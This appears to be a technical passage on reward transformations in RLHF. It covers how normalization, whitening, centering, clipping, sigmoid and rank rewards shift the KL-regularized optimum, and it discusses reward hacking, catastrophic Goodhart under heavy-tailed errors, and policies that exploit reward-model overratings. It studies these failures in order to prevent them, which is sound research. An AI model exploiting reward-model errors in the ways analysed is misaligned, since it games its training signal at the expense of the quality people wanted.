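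$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* to work out how much reward training can gain:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution $\pi^*$ is optimal because the objective equals $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

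So the best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. For two responses, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) uses this ratio to explain reward hacking in image generators. If two images were equally likely before training and the proxy reward scores the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often.

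The ratio depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant $C(x)$ to every score on a prompt does not change the optimum, even if the constant differs between prompts. A reward model's nearly arbitrary offset is therefore harmless here.

Dividing every score by $s$ does change the optimum. The exponent becomes $(r_1 - r_2)/(s\beta)$, which is what the raw scores would give with a KL coefficient of $s\beta$, the *effective KL coefficient*. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the scores have a standard deviation of 2, normalization raises the effective coefficient to 1 and halves the optimization pressure. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it lowers the effective coefficient to 0.25 and doubles the pressure.

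### A worked example with Gaussian scores

Suppose the reference model's responses to a prompt have scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Multiplying that curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives another bell curve of the same width, moved up by $s^2/\beta$. The KL divergence between two such curves is the squared distance between their means divided by $2s^2$, so the optimum sits at

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

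The table applies this with $\beta = 0.5$ and $s = 2$. KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The last row gives the equivalent of each divergence in *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a bound that Eisenstein and colleagues quote.

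| | Raw scores | Normalized scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 1 |
| Effective KL coefficient | 0.5 | 1 |
| KL divergence at the optimum | 8 nats | 2 nats |
| Gain in average score, in raw units | 8 | 4 |
| Comparable best-of-n | about 8,100 samples | about 19 samples |

Normalization cuts the divergence to a quarter but the gain only to half. The extra reward gained without normalization requires much more movement away from the reference model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove, without assuming a Gaussian distribution, that the gain at the optimum equals $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences, one measured in each direction. In the Gaussian case the two are equal, so the unnormalized gain is $0.5 \times (8+8) = 8$, which matches the earlier figure.

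The formula shows how the optimum moves, but it predicts poorly where a real run ends. The one-billion-parameter reward models that Huang and colleagues trained gave scores with an average standard deviation of 1.66 on validation data, and PPO used a $\beta$ of 0.05. With these values, the formula puts the optimum at a divergence of about 550 nats and the average score 55 points above its starting level. However, the highest score in the validation data was about 8, and the two runs that ended in summaries without spaces had divergences of around 50 and 85. The prediction is far off because real scores don't have a Gaussian tail extending 33 standard deviations, and because training stops long before the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and a third training method gained much less reward than the theoretical limit at every divergence they measured, while best-of-n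 came close to it.

### What rescaling does to the reward model's errors

An error in the reward is exponentiated along with the rest of the reward. If a reward model scores a nonsensical response 3 points too high, then with $\beta = 0.5$ and raw scores, the error multiplies the odds of that response by $e^6$, or about 400. If the scores are first divided by 2, it multiplies the odds by $e^3$, or about 20. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the loss of true reward from training on a proxy depends on an exponential of the error divided by the KL coefficient. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out.

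Raising $\beta$ to 1 would have had the same result, so this is an argument for a larger effective KL coefficient, not for normalization. With one fixed divisor for all prompts, the optimum under normalized scores is the optimum under raw scores for some other $\beta$. Such a divisor can't make a reward model harder to hack. It only determines how far the policy moves along a path set by the reward model and the reference model. If an experiment turns on normalization, leaves $\beta$ unchanged and finds less hacking, the stronger effective KL penalty may be the cause. A fair test adjusts $\beta$ for each condition or compares the policies at equal divergence.

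Normalization makes it easier to reuse the same $\beta$ with different reward models. Huang and colleagues used one $\beta$ for all their runs, but their reward models had average standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A one-standard-deviation gain in reward therefore counted about 40% more relative to the KL penalty with the largest model than with the middle one.

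This was not obviously a mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, widely spread scores mean that the reward model is confident in its comparisons, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model was also the most accurate of the three. Dividing by the standard deviation discards this information. If a reward model can barely tell the responses apart, its scores have a small standard deviation, and normalization scales them up until they affect training as much as a good model's scores. That seems a real drawback to weigh against the convenience of normalization.

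The optimum depends on how much scores vary between responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's arbitrary offset cancels. But code usually computes the standard deviation over many prompts at once, so the offsets still affect the divisor. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 1.7. The overall standard deviation is then $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.7^2}$, or about 2, and normalization halves the score differences between responses to the same prompt.

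### Before or after the penalty

All of this assumes that the division happens before the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. The response that scored 4.50 in the PPO example had penalties totaling 0.50, or 11% of its score. Dividing the score by 2 first gives 2.25 − 0.50, which raises the penalty to 22% of the score. Dividing after subtracting the penalty gives 2.25 − 0.25, which keeps it at 11%. Reward whitening divides the combined reward, so its division does not change the effective KL coefficient.

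GRPO keeps the penalty in the loss, so dividing the reward or the advantage rescales the reward but not the penalty, which changes the balance between them. This includes whitening the advantages, which does not change that balance in PPO.

Without a KL penalty, dividing the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal policy, which puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. The scale can only affect how fast training reaches that policy, and advantage whitening and Adam remove most of that effect.

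### Are both steps redundant?

Jiacheng Liu takes this reasoning further in a blog post, *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO*. Liu treats each step as replacing a reward $r$ with $wr + b$.

Whitening shifts and rescales every token's reward, so the sum of the rewards still to come, $G_t$, becomes $wG_t + b'$, where $w$ is the scale factor and $b'$ is the total shift. If the critic learns to predict $wV_t + b'$ instead of $V_t$, the shift cancels when the code subtracts the prediction, and the advantage is multiplied by $w$. Advantage whitening then removes $w$. The critic's loss also changes by a constant factor, but adjusting the weight on that loss can compensate.

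Normalization does the same to the reward model's score alone. If the user also multiplies the KL coefficient by $w$, the whole reward changes by a factor of $w$, and the first argument applies again.

Liu concludes that other settings can reproduce the effect of both tricks. This is correct for normalization, which has the same effect on the optimum as changing the KL coefficient $\beta$. But deleting the normalization from a working program and keeping the old $\beta$ changes the optimum.

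The post's footnotes list several simplifications. The one about generalized advantage estimation is harmless because the estimator is linear in the rewards and the critic's predictions, but others need closer examination.

The first is that real code computes $w$ and $b$ from each batch. Liu answers that a large batch comes close to the population values. For normally distributed data, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from $n$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$. With 512 responses per batch, as in Huang and colleagues' summarization runs, the error is 3%, which hardly matters. With 16 responses it is 18%, and a single extreme score can make it larger.

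The critic also needs time to learn its new target. Huang and colleagues started their critic as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions were in raw score units. If such a program then divided scores by 2, the response with a score of 4.50 would earn 1.75 after penalties while the critic still predicted 3.2, so a response that was better than expected would get a negative advantage. Advantage whitening subtracts the part of this error that all responses share, but not the part that varies between prompts. OpenAI's 2019 code avoided the mismatch by starting the critic's output at zero, though the critic then had to learn the level of the rewards.

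Liu's proof also treats $w$ as a constant throughout training. Running normalization breaks that assumption.

### When the divisor moves during training

With running statistics, the effective KL coefficient is $\beta$ times the current standard deviation of the scores, so it changes during training. Suppose the standard deviation starts at 2 and falls to 0.5 as the policy's responses become more alike. A response one raw point above average then gets a normalized reward of 0.5 at the beginning and 2 at the end, so the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty quadruples even though $\beta$ is fixed. In the Gaussian example, the effective coefficient falls from 1 to 0.25 and the optimal KL divergence rises from 2 nats to 32.

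This can reinforce itself, because stronger pressure makes responses more alike, which lowers the standard deviation again. OpenAI's adaptive KL controller would counteract this by raising $\beta$, but at 2% per update, quadrupling $\beta$ takes about 70 updates.

Optimization pressure weakens when the running standard deviation grows, and hacking can make it grow. Suppose ordinary scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and an exploit adds 8 points. When 10% of responses use the exploit, the standard deviation is 2.6 and the exploit is worth 3.1 normalized points instead of 8. At 50% it is worth 1.9. Running normalization therefore slows the exploit as it spreads, but it slows real improvements by the same factor. The effect also fades near the end, since the standard deviation is back down to 1.3 once 99% of responses use the exploit. How quickly the standard deviation responds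 depends on the averaging. A mean and variance over all past scores, as in PPO-max, respond slowly, while statistics from the latest batch respond at once. Fixed statistics from the reference model, which OpenAI used in 2019, don't change.

The running mean also drifts, but this doesn't change the optimum. Subtracting the mean keeps the average normalized score near zero however much the policy improves or degenerates, so anyone monitoring training needs the raw score to see those changes.

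One experiment suggests that a falling effective coefficient need not be bad. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Each reset multiplies the probabilities by another $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $i$ completed rounds the optimum is the one that a coefficient of $\beta/i$ would give with the original reference model. Lowering $\beta$ directly to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ did notably better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as resets. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy near the region where the reward model was good in the previous round, which a smaller $\beta$ does not do.

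That schedule relaxed the penalty by a planned amount at planned times. Running normalization relaxes it whenever the scores bunch together, which may happen because the policy has converged on good answers or on a single exploit. The result shows that relaxing the penalty can be useful, but it is little evidence about the effect of relaxing it without a plan.

### Per-token constants and the length of responses

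Liu's argument has a more serious gap in the offset $b$, because the effect of a constant depends heavily on where the code adds it. Reward normalization subtracts its mean from the score on the last token, so the constant applies once per response. Whitening acts on every token, so a response receives the constant as many times as it has tokens.

The version of whitening that restores the mean turns each token's reward into

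$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m = \frac{r_t}{s} + m\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over all tokens in the batch. The second term is the same for every token.

If every response has 50 tokens, with a reward of 1 on the last token and 0 on the rest, and there is no KL penalty, then $m$ is 0.02 and $s$ is 0.14. Whitening multiplies the final reward by 7.14 and then adds −0.123 to every token's reward, so the total for a 50-token response is still 1. A batch of one 40-token and one 60-token response has the same $m$ and $s$, and therefore the same coefficients. The table gives the totals for different lengths with these coefficients, along with the totals for whitening that doesn't restore the mean and for a batch in which every response scores −1.

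| Length | Score 1, mean restored | Score 1, mean not restored | Score −1, mean restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 2.23 | 1.43 | −2.23 |
| 50 tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 60 tokens | −0.23 | −1.43 | 0.23 |

The reward model gave the 40-token and 60-token responses the same score, but after whitening, the shorter one's total reward is 2.46 higher. In raw units, each extra token lowers the total by 0.017 points, so 20 extra tokens lower it by 0.34, about a third of the whole score. These figures include adding the mean back after whitening, which helps little, since without that step each extra token would lower the total by 0.020.

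When the scores are negative, the preference reverses and longer responses earn more. The sign of $m$ depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point, so an offset that does not change the optimum can still create a preference for short or long responses.

Liu noticed that the offset depends on the number of tokens left, and suggested that the critic could learn to predict roughly how many the policy will write. The critic can do that, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the policy chooses when to end the response. Suppose the policy in the example has reached the 40th token and is equally likely to stop there or go on to the 60th. Stopping brings a return of 7.02 from that point on, and continuing brings 4.56. A perfect critic predicts the average, 5.79, so stopping has an advantage of +1.23 and continuing has −1.23, whereas both would be zero without whitening.

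OpenAI's 2019 code couldn't show this effect. On the stylistic tasks, it always sampled exactly 24 tokens, even if the model produced an end-of-text marker earlier. The shift therefore changed every response's total reward by the same amount and didn't favor any response over another. Code that copies the whitening step but lets responses end at different points can show the effect.

Huang and colleagues trained summarization models with and without whitening. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often, but among summaries of similar length the two sets of models did about equally well. Both the shorter summaries and the similar quality at equal length fit the algebra. The reward models gave human-written summaries an average score of 0, so a policy that beats those summaries has mostly positive scores and a reason to be brief. Since whitening scales the score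 and the penalty together, it should have little other effect on quality. The experiment supports this explanation but does not prove it, because it did not isolate the effect of the constant.

### Centering and what it changes

Subtracting a constant from the final score doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can change how quickly the policy learns. The update multiplies the log-probability gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, by the reward minus a baseline. This gradient averages to zero over the policy's own responses because their probabilities always add up to 1. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the response therefore leaves the average update unchanged and affects only its noise.

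Suppose two prompts have reward offsets of +5 and −5, and each has one response a point above the prompt's average and one a point below. The scores are 6, 4, −4 and −6. The global mean is already 0, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the update raises the probability of both responses to the first prompt and lowers the probability of both responses to the second. These effects cancel over many samples, but they make up most of the update from any single batch. Subtracting each prompt's own average instead leaves 1, −1, 1 and −1. If the code then divides by the standard deviation, the useful gap between a prompt's two responses stays at 2, whereas with the global mean it shrinks to about 0.4.

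PPO's critic and GRPO's group mean both provide a per-prompt baseline, so also subtracting a global mean adds little in either method. More efficient learning lets the policy reach the reward model's errors in fewer steps, but it doesn't change the incentive to exploit them. Centering matters more when a sigmoid or a clip follows it, because it then determines which scores fall on the flat part of that function.

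Centering the reward model during its own training is different because it can change what the model learns. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced a penalty on the squared sum of a pair's scores to make several reward models comparable. In principle, the penalty need not worsen the model's fit, because an offset $C(x)$ can always bring a pair's sum to zero without changing the gap between the scores. The penalty is off by default in Hugging Face's TRL library, and the *TRL documentation* gives an example weight of 0.01.

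In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) center rewards by pushing their sum in each batch toward zero, which they say also restrains extreme scores. They present this as a remedy for "over-optimization", by which they mean a reward model that fits its training data but generalizes badly to new inputs. This is a cause of overoptimization in the policy, which is a different problem. The algebra gives no reason why a zero sum alone should limit extremes, since scores of 100 and −100 also sum to zero, so any benefit must come from how the network learns under the constraint. *BaseReward* (2025), on reward models for images and text, tested the squared-sum penalty with weights up to 0.1 and left it out of its default recipe.

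The strongest results for centering come from a different kind of problem. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, study *continuing* tasks, which never end, such as managing a queue of jobs for a set of servers. They subtract the average reward per step from every reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ splits into

$$v(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + \tilde v(s)$$

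where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward per step and $\tilde v(s)$ is what distinguishes this state from the others. The first part is the same everywhere and useless for choosing an action, but it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In a loop of three states that pays 3 points per round, the values at $\gamma = 0.99$ are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centering they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, and the critic no longer has to learn a constant of 100 before it can see differences of 1.

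On the queuing task, centering reduced the typical size of the values learned by Q-learning (the method behind DQN) at $\gamma = 0.999$ from 1,434 to 0.51. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward substantially changed the performance of ordinary Q-learning but did not affect the centered version. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) repeated the test with five algorithms, including PPO, on simulated robots and Atari games. Centering improved results on many tasks and harmed none, although performance still declined somewhat as $\gamma$ approached 1.

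Those gains don't carry over to tasks that end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where each step earns a reward of −1 until the program reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. Subtracting the average reward of −1 makes every step worth 0, and wandering forever becomes as good as going straight to the goal. A language model's response is also a task that ends, and the model's output determines when. Adding a constant to the reward on the last token is safe because each response receives it once, but adding it on every token rewards or penalizes length, depending on the constant's sign.

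## The theory of clipped and saturating rewards

If a transformation $f$ is applied to the reward $r$, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{f(r)/\beta}$ instead of $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. Dividing every score by 2 therefore has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, but no choice of $\beta$ reproduces the effect of a clip or a sigmoid.

With the five raw scores from earlier (0, 1, 2, 3 and 12), training to the optimum raises the log-odds of the 12 over the 3 by nine times as much as those of the 3 over the 2, whatever $\beta$ is. After a sigmoid, the factor is only 1.2. The raw and sigmoid rewards therefore lead to different policies even if both runs reach the optimum.

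### Slope as pressure

For two responses with nearly equal scores, the difference in transformed reward is about $f'(r)$ times the difference in raw reward. The slope of $f$ therefore sets the optimization pressure at each score, and the effective KL coefficient there is $\beta/f'(r)$. Above a hard ceiling the slope is zero, so a higher score adds no reward to offset the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

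The slope of the sigmoid at a centered score $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, and that of the log-sigmoid is $1-\sigma(z)$.

| Centered score | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the sigmoid | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.007 |
| Effective KL coefficient under the sigmoid | 150β | 9.5β | 4β | 9.5β | 150β |
| Slope of the log-sigmoid | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
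| Slope with a hard ceiling at 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so applying it to the score without lowering $\beta$ makes the KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to the score. When an experiment does this, some of the benefit may come from the stronger penalty rather than the shape of the curve. The sigmoid also flattens at low scores, so slightly improving a very bad response barely raises its reward, while the log-sigmoid keeps nearly its full slope there.

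Applying a strictly increasing $f$ to the rewards does not change which response best-of-n sampling selects. A hard clip is not strictly increasing, because it gives all responses that score above the ceiling the same reward, and best-of-n then has to break the tie some other way.

Changing the spacing between reward scores affects reinforcement learning even when their order stays the same. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) stretched the extreme scores, which is the opposite of saturation. They raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, so with the power 8 a score of 2 becomes 256 and a 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores with GRPO and a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. The proxy reward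 generally kept rising while the gold reward rose and then collapsed, and this separation between the two became clearer as the power increased. The power changes the scale of the scores as well as their relative spacing, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation should remove most of the difference in scale.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Stretching the scale gives more weight to rare, very high scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that such scores can make a KL penalty completely ineffective. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

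The theorem assumes that the proxy reward of the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Under this assumption, for any average reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches that reward within the budget. The theorem applies to language models because each step only appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The proof constructs the policy. Start from the reference model and change only the total probability of responses that score above $t$, raising it to $c/t$. These responses add at least about $c$ to the average reward. The KL cost is roughly

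$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/P(U>t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain falls toward zero as the threshold rises. The table shows this divergence for a gain of at least about 10 points ($c = 10$) with three different tails.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | Power law, $P = t^{-3}$ | Exponential, $P = e^{-t}$ | Standard bell curve |
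|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10 nats | 500,000 nats |

Only the power law is heavy-tailed. Under it, a policy can gain 10 points of proxy reward by producing a vastly overrated response once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behaving as before, while its true utility hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility is light-tailed, its average cannot end up above the reference model's level as the divergence shrinks to zero, even while the proxy reward grows without limit. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

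The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence would both grow during training, in which case true utility could grow too.

This failure cannot occur when the errors are light-tailed, because a small divergence then allows only a small change in average reward. If the errors are also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, lowering $\beta$ toward zero raises true utility without bound.

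Independence is a strong assumption, and without it, light tails do not guarantee that selecting harder on the score keeps improving true utility. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that makes large random errors on mediocre responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then all go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so further selection stops improving true utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether over-optimizing the measure is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and report that with light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. Their conditions presumably exclude cases like the one Kwa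 and colleagues describe.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, and so did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. One outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings also followed a bell curve.

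Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so a further search looked for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the Llama model would almost never write it, since its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13 nats and raise its average reward by only about 0.02 points.

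These reward models therefore look light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. Yet Gao and colleagues had found overoptimization with similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because a response's error is not independent of its true quality, and responses with large errors may be worse than average. If so, heavy tails do not explain the overoptimization seen so far.

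A search can also miss high-scoring outputs that a policy reaches in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by sending it raw token IDs that didn't have to form sensible text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's, and a second reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. The setting is artificial, but it shows that a reward model can look harmless on ordinary text and still have a long upper tail on other inputs.

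Their remedy leaves the reward unchanged and replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes a policy much more heavily for making a rare response many times more likely. With the order-2 version, the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, rather than by an exponential of the score. With the Rényi penalty, the gold reward rose and then levelled off in both experiments.

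### What a bound changes

The construction in the theorem needs ever more extreme scores, so it doesn't work when the reward is bounded. Kwa and colleagues point out that a policy can raise its average proxy reward by hacking more often or more severely. Once a hack earns the maximum reward, making it more severe can't raise the average further. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that raising the average by $\delta$ requires a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least $2\delta^2$ nats, so going from 0.5 to 0.9 requires at least 0.32 nats.

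The bound has to apply to each response's reward rather than to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a sigmoid to the average reward and subtracts a KL penalty. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can push that average far into the flat part of the sigmoid with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. Every near-optimal policy therefore has about the same true utility as the reference model.

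Even a limit on how much each response's probability can grow gives little protection at commonly used values of $\beta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy multiplies no response's probability by more than $e^{1/\beta}$. The proofs in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) use the same kind of limit. It is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$, but 22,000 at 0.1 and 485 million at 0.05, which would allow a very rare exploit to become common.

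*SAGE* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, proves a related result for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. If the reference model earns a nonzero reward with probability $p$, the optimum differs from the reference model by at most $(e^{R_{\max}/\beta}-1)\,p$ in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of responses. *SAGE* treats this as a drawback because the limit that protects against rare exploits also makes it hard for training to reach correct answers that the reference model rarely finds.

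A bound can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose true objective, profit, is itself heavy-tailed. Clipping would leave the program indifferent to huge gains and losses.

### The log-sigmoid as a probability

A bound alone does not determine the shape of the curve below it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a shape from a definition of the goal. They suppose that each response is either good or not, and that training should make a response more likely in proportion to its chance of being good, raised to the power $1/\beta$:

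$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

The optimum for a reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{u/\beta}$. The two match when $u = \log P(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. If "good" means that people would prefer the response to a chosen reference response, the Bradley–Terry model gives that probability as $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, so

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

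Centering is essential here, because a non-linear function is sensitive to the arbitrary offset $C(x)$.

Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, raw scores make the optimal policy favor the second by an extra factor of 10, although a reward model probably can't distinguish the two reliably. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

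The derivation extends to several rewards. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and response, the probability that a response is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the two transformed rewards, so adding them acts as a logical AND. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores both add up to 4.4, but the sum of transformed rewards is higher for the balanced response, which is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects (0.81 versus 0.45).

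Wang and colleagues tested this by training a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, using reward models with 220 million parameters. For helpfulness, they set $r_{\text{ref}}$ to an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". They varied the KL coefficient from roughly 0.02 to 0.14 for transformed helpfulness rewards and 0.09 to 0.29 for raw ones, so that both sets of runs would reach similar KL divergences.

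Both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge gave the transformed reward a higher win rate over the starting model than the untransformed reward at every KL divergence. A heavier KL penalty therefore can't explain the improvement. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones and may share some of their errors, so the PaLM 2 result is a useful check.

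Policies trained on transformed rewards also had fewer very high and very low scores at about the same divergence. They relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or other professional, two tricks that the reward models scored too highly. Centering alone left the results unchanged, as expected from the algebra, and the log-sigmoid without centering gave worse results than raw scores did.

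For the combined goal, a response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The sum of transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards in PPO and best-of-n with up to 191 samples. Transforming two rewards before adding them can change which response ranks first in best-of-n, while transforming a single reward cannot. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains in best-of-n and at low divergence mainly to the AND effect, because there was little hacking to prevent. The gap widened at high divergence, as the policies trained on raw sums deteriorated.

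### What saturation costs

A reward ceiling affects real improvements as well as exploits. With a ceiling at 5, responses that score 6 and 12 earn the same reward, even if the second is much better. The optimal policy then produces the two in the same ratio as the reference model, because only the KL penalty still affects their relative probability. If the code also whitens per-token rewards, the constant it adds to each token can favor the shorter or the longer response. A smooth curve avoids exact ties, but at a centered score of 5 the sigmoid's slope is so small that minor terms in the reward can easily outweigh a difference in score.

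The effect of a saturating reward depends heavily on where the curve flattens. Fu and colleagues, whose method applies a sigmoid to the centered score, found that when the reward model's estimated preference exceeded about 0.8, it no longer tracked judged quality well. That threshold corresponds to a centered score of 1.4, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. A sigmoid of standard width therefore leaves the policy with a considerable incentive to raise its score in a region where this reward model was already unreliable.

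A badly placed center can also slow learning from the start. If an uncentered sigmoid receives scores that are 2.39 too high, which is one standard deviation across Huang and colleagues' reward models, its slope at a typical response drops from 0.25 to 0.08. With an offset of 5, the slope is 0.007 and the policy barely learns from the reward.

Wang and colleagues explain that if the reference value in the log-sigmoid is too low, the reward saturates while responses are still poor. If it is too high, all scores fall on the straight part of the curve and the transformation has almost no effect.

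### Fixed and moving ceilings

Fu and colleagues test two kinds of clipping. One uses a fixed ceiling of 5. The other sets the ceiling one standard deviation above the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's average score. This running ceiling limits the reward a response can receive at any one moment, but it sets no final limit on the score worth pursuing.

Reward hacking can raise a ceiling that is set from running statistics. Suppose ordinary responses average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and an exploit scores about 12. If the statistics follow the current policy closely, the ceiling starts at 3. It rises to 3.5 when 1% of responses use the exploit, to 6.2 at 10% and to 12.1 at 50%, where it hardly limits the exploit's reward. The exploit's reward therefore grows as the exploit spreads, whereas running normalization shrinks it over this range.

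Whether the center is fixed also matters for sigmoid rewards. If the center comes from a frozen reference model's responses, the curve flattens at one level of raw score. If it is the current policy's average, the steep part of the curve shifts up as the policy's scores rise, so the pressure to raise them never fades.

### Ranks instead of scores

Replacing a score with its rank makes the reward bounded and independent of the reward model's scale. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) reward each response by the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that it outscores. They prove that maximizing this share under a KL penalty gives the best trade-off between win rate over the reference model and divergence from it. Using the logarithm of the share as the reward gives a known objective for training a model to imitate best-of-n.

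The best transformation also depends on how people will use the model. Other functions of the rank do better if a system will draw several responses and keep the best, or if an attacker will draw several and keep the worst. Transformations designed for these two cases improved win rates by up to 3–8% in experiments.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use nearly the same reward for a different reason. Their method needs the normalizing constant $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. With raw scores, rare high values dominate that average. They calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples for normally distributed scores and $\beta = 0.1$. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any reward model, so the constant is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$.

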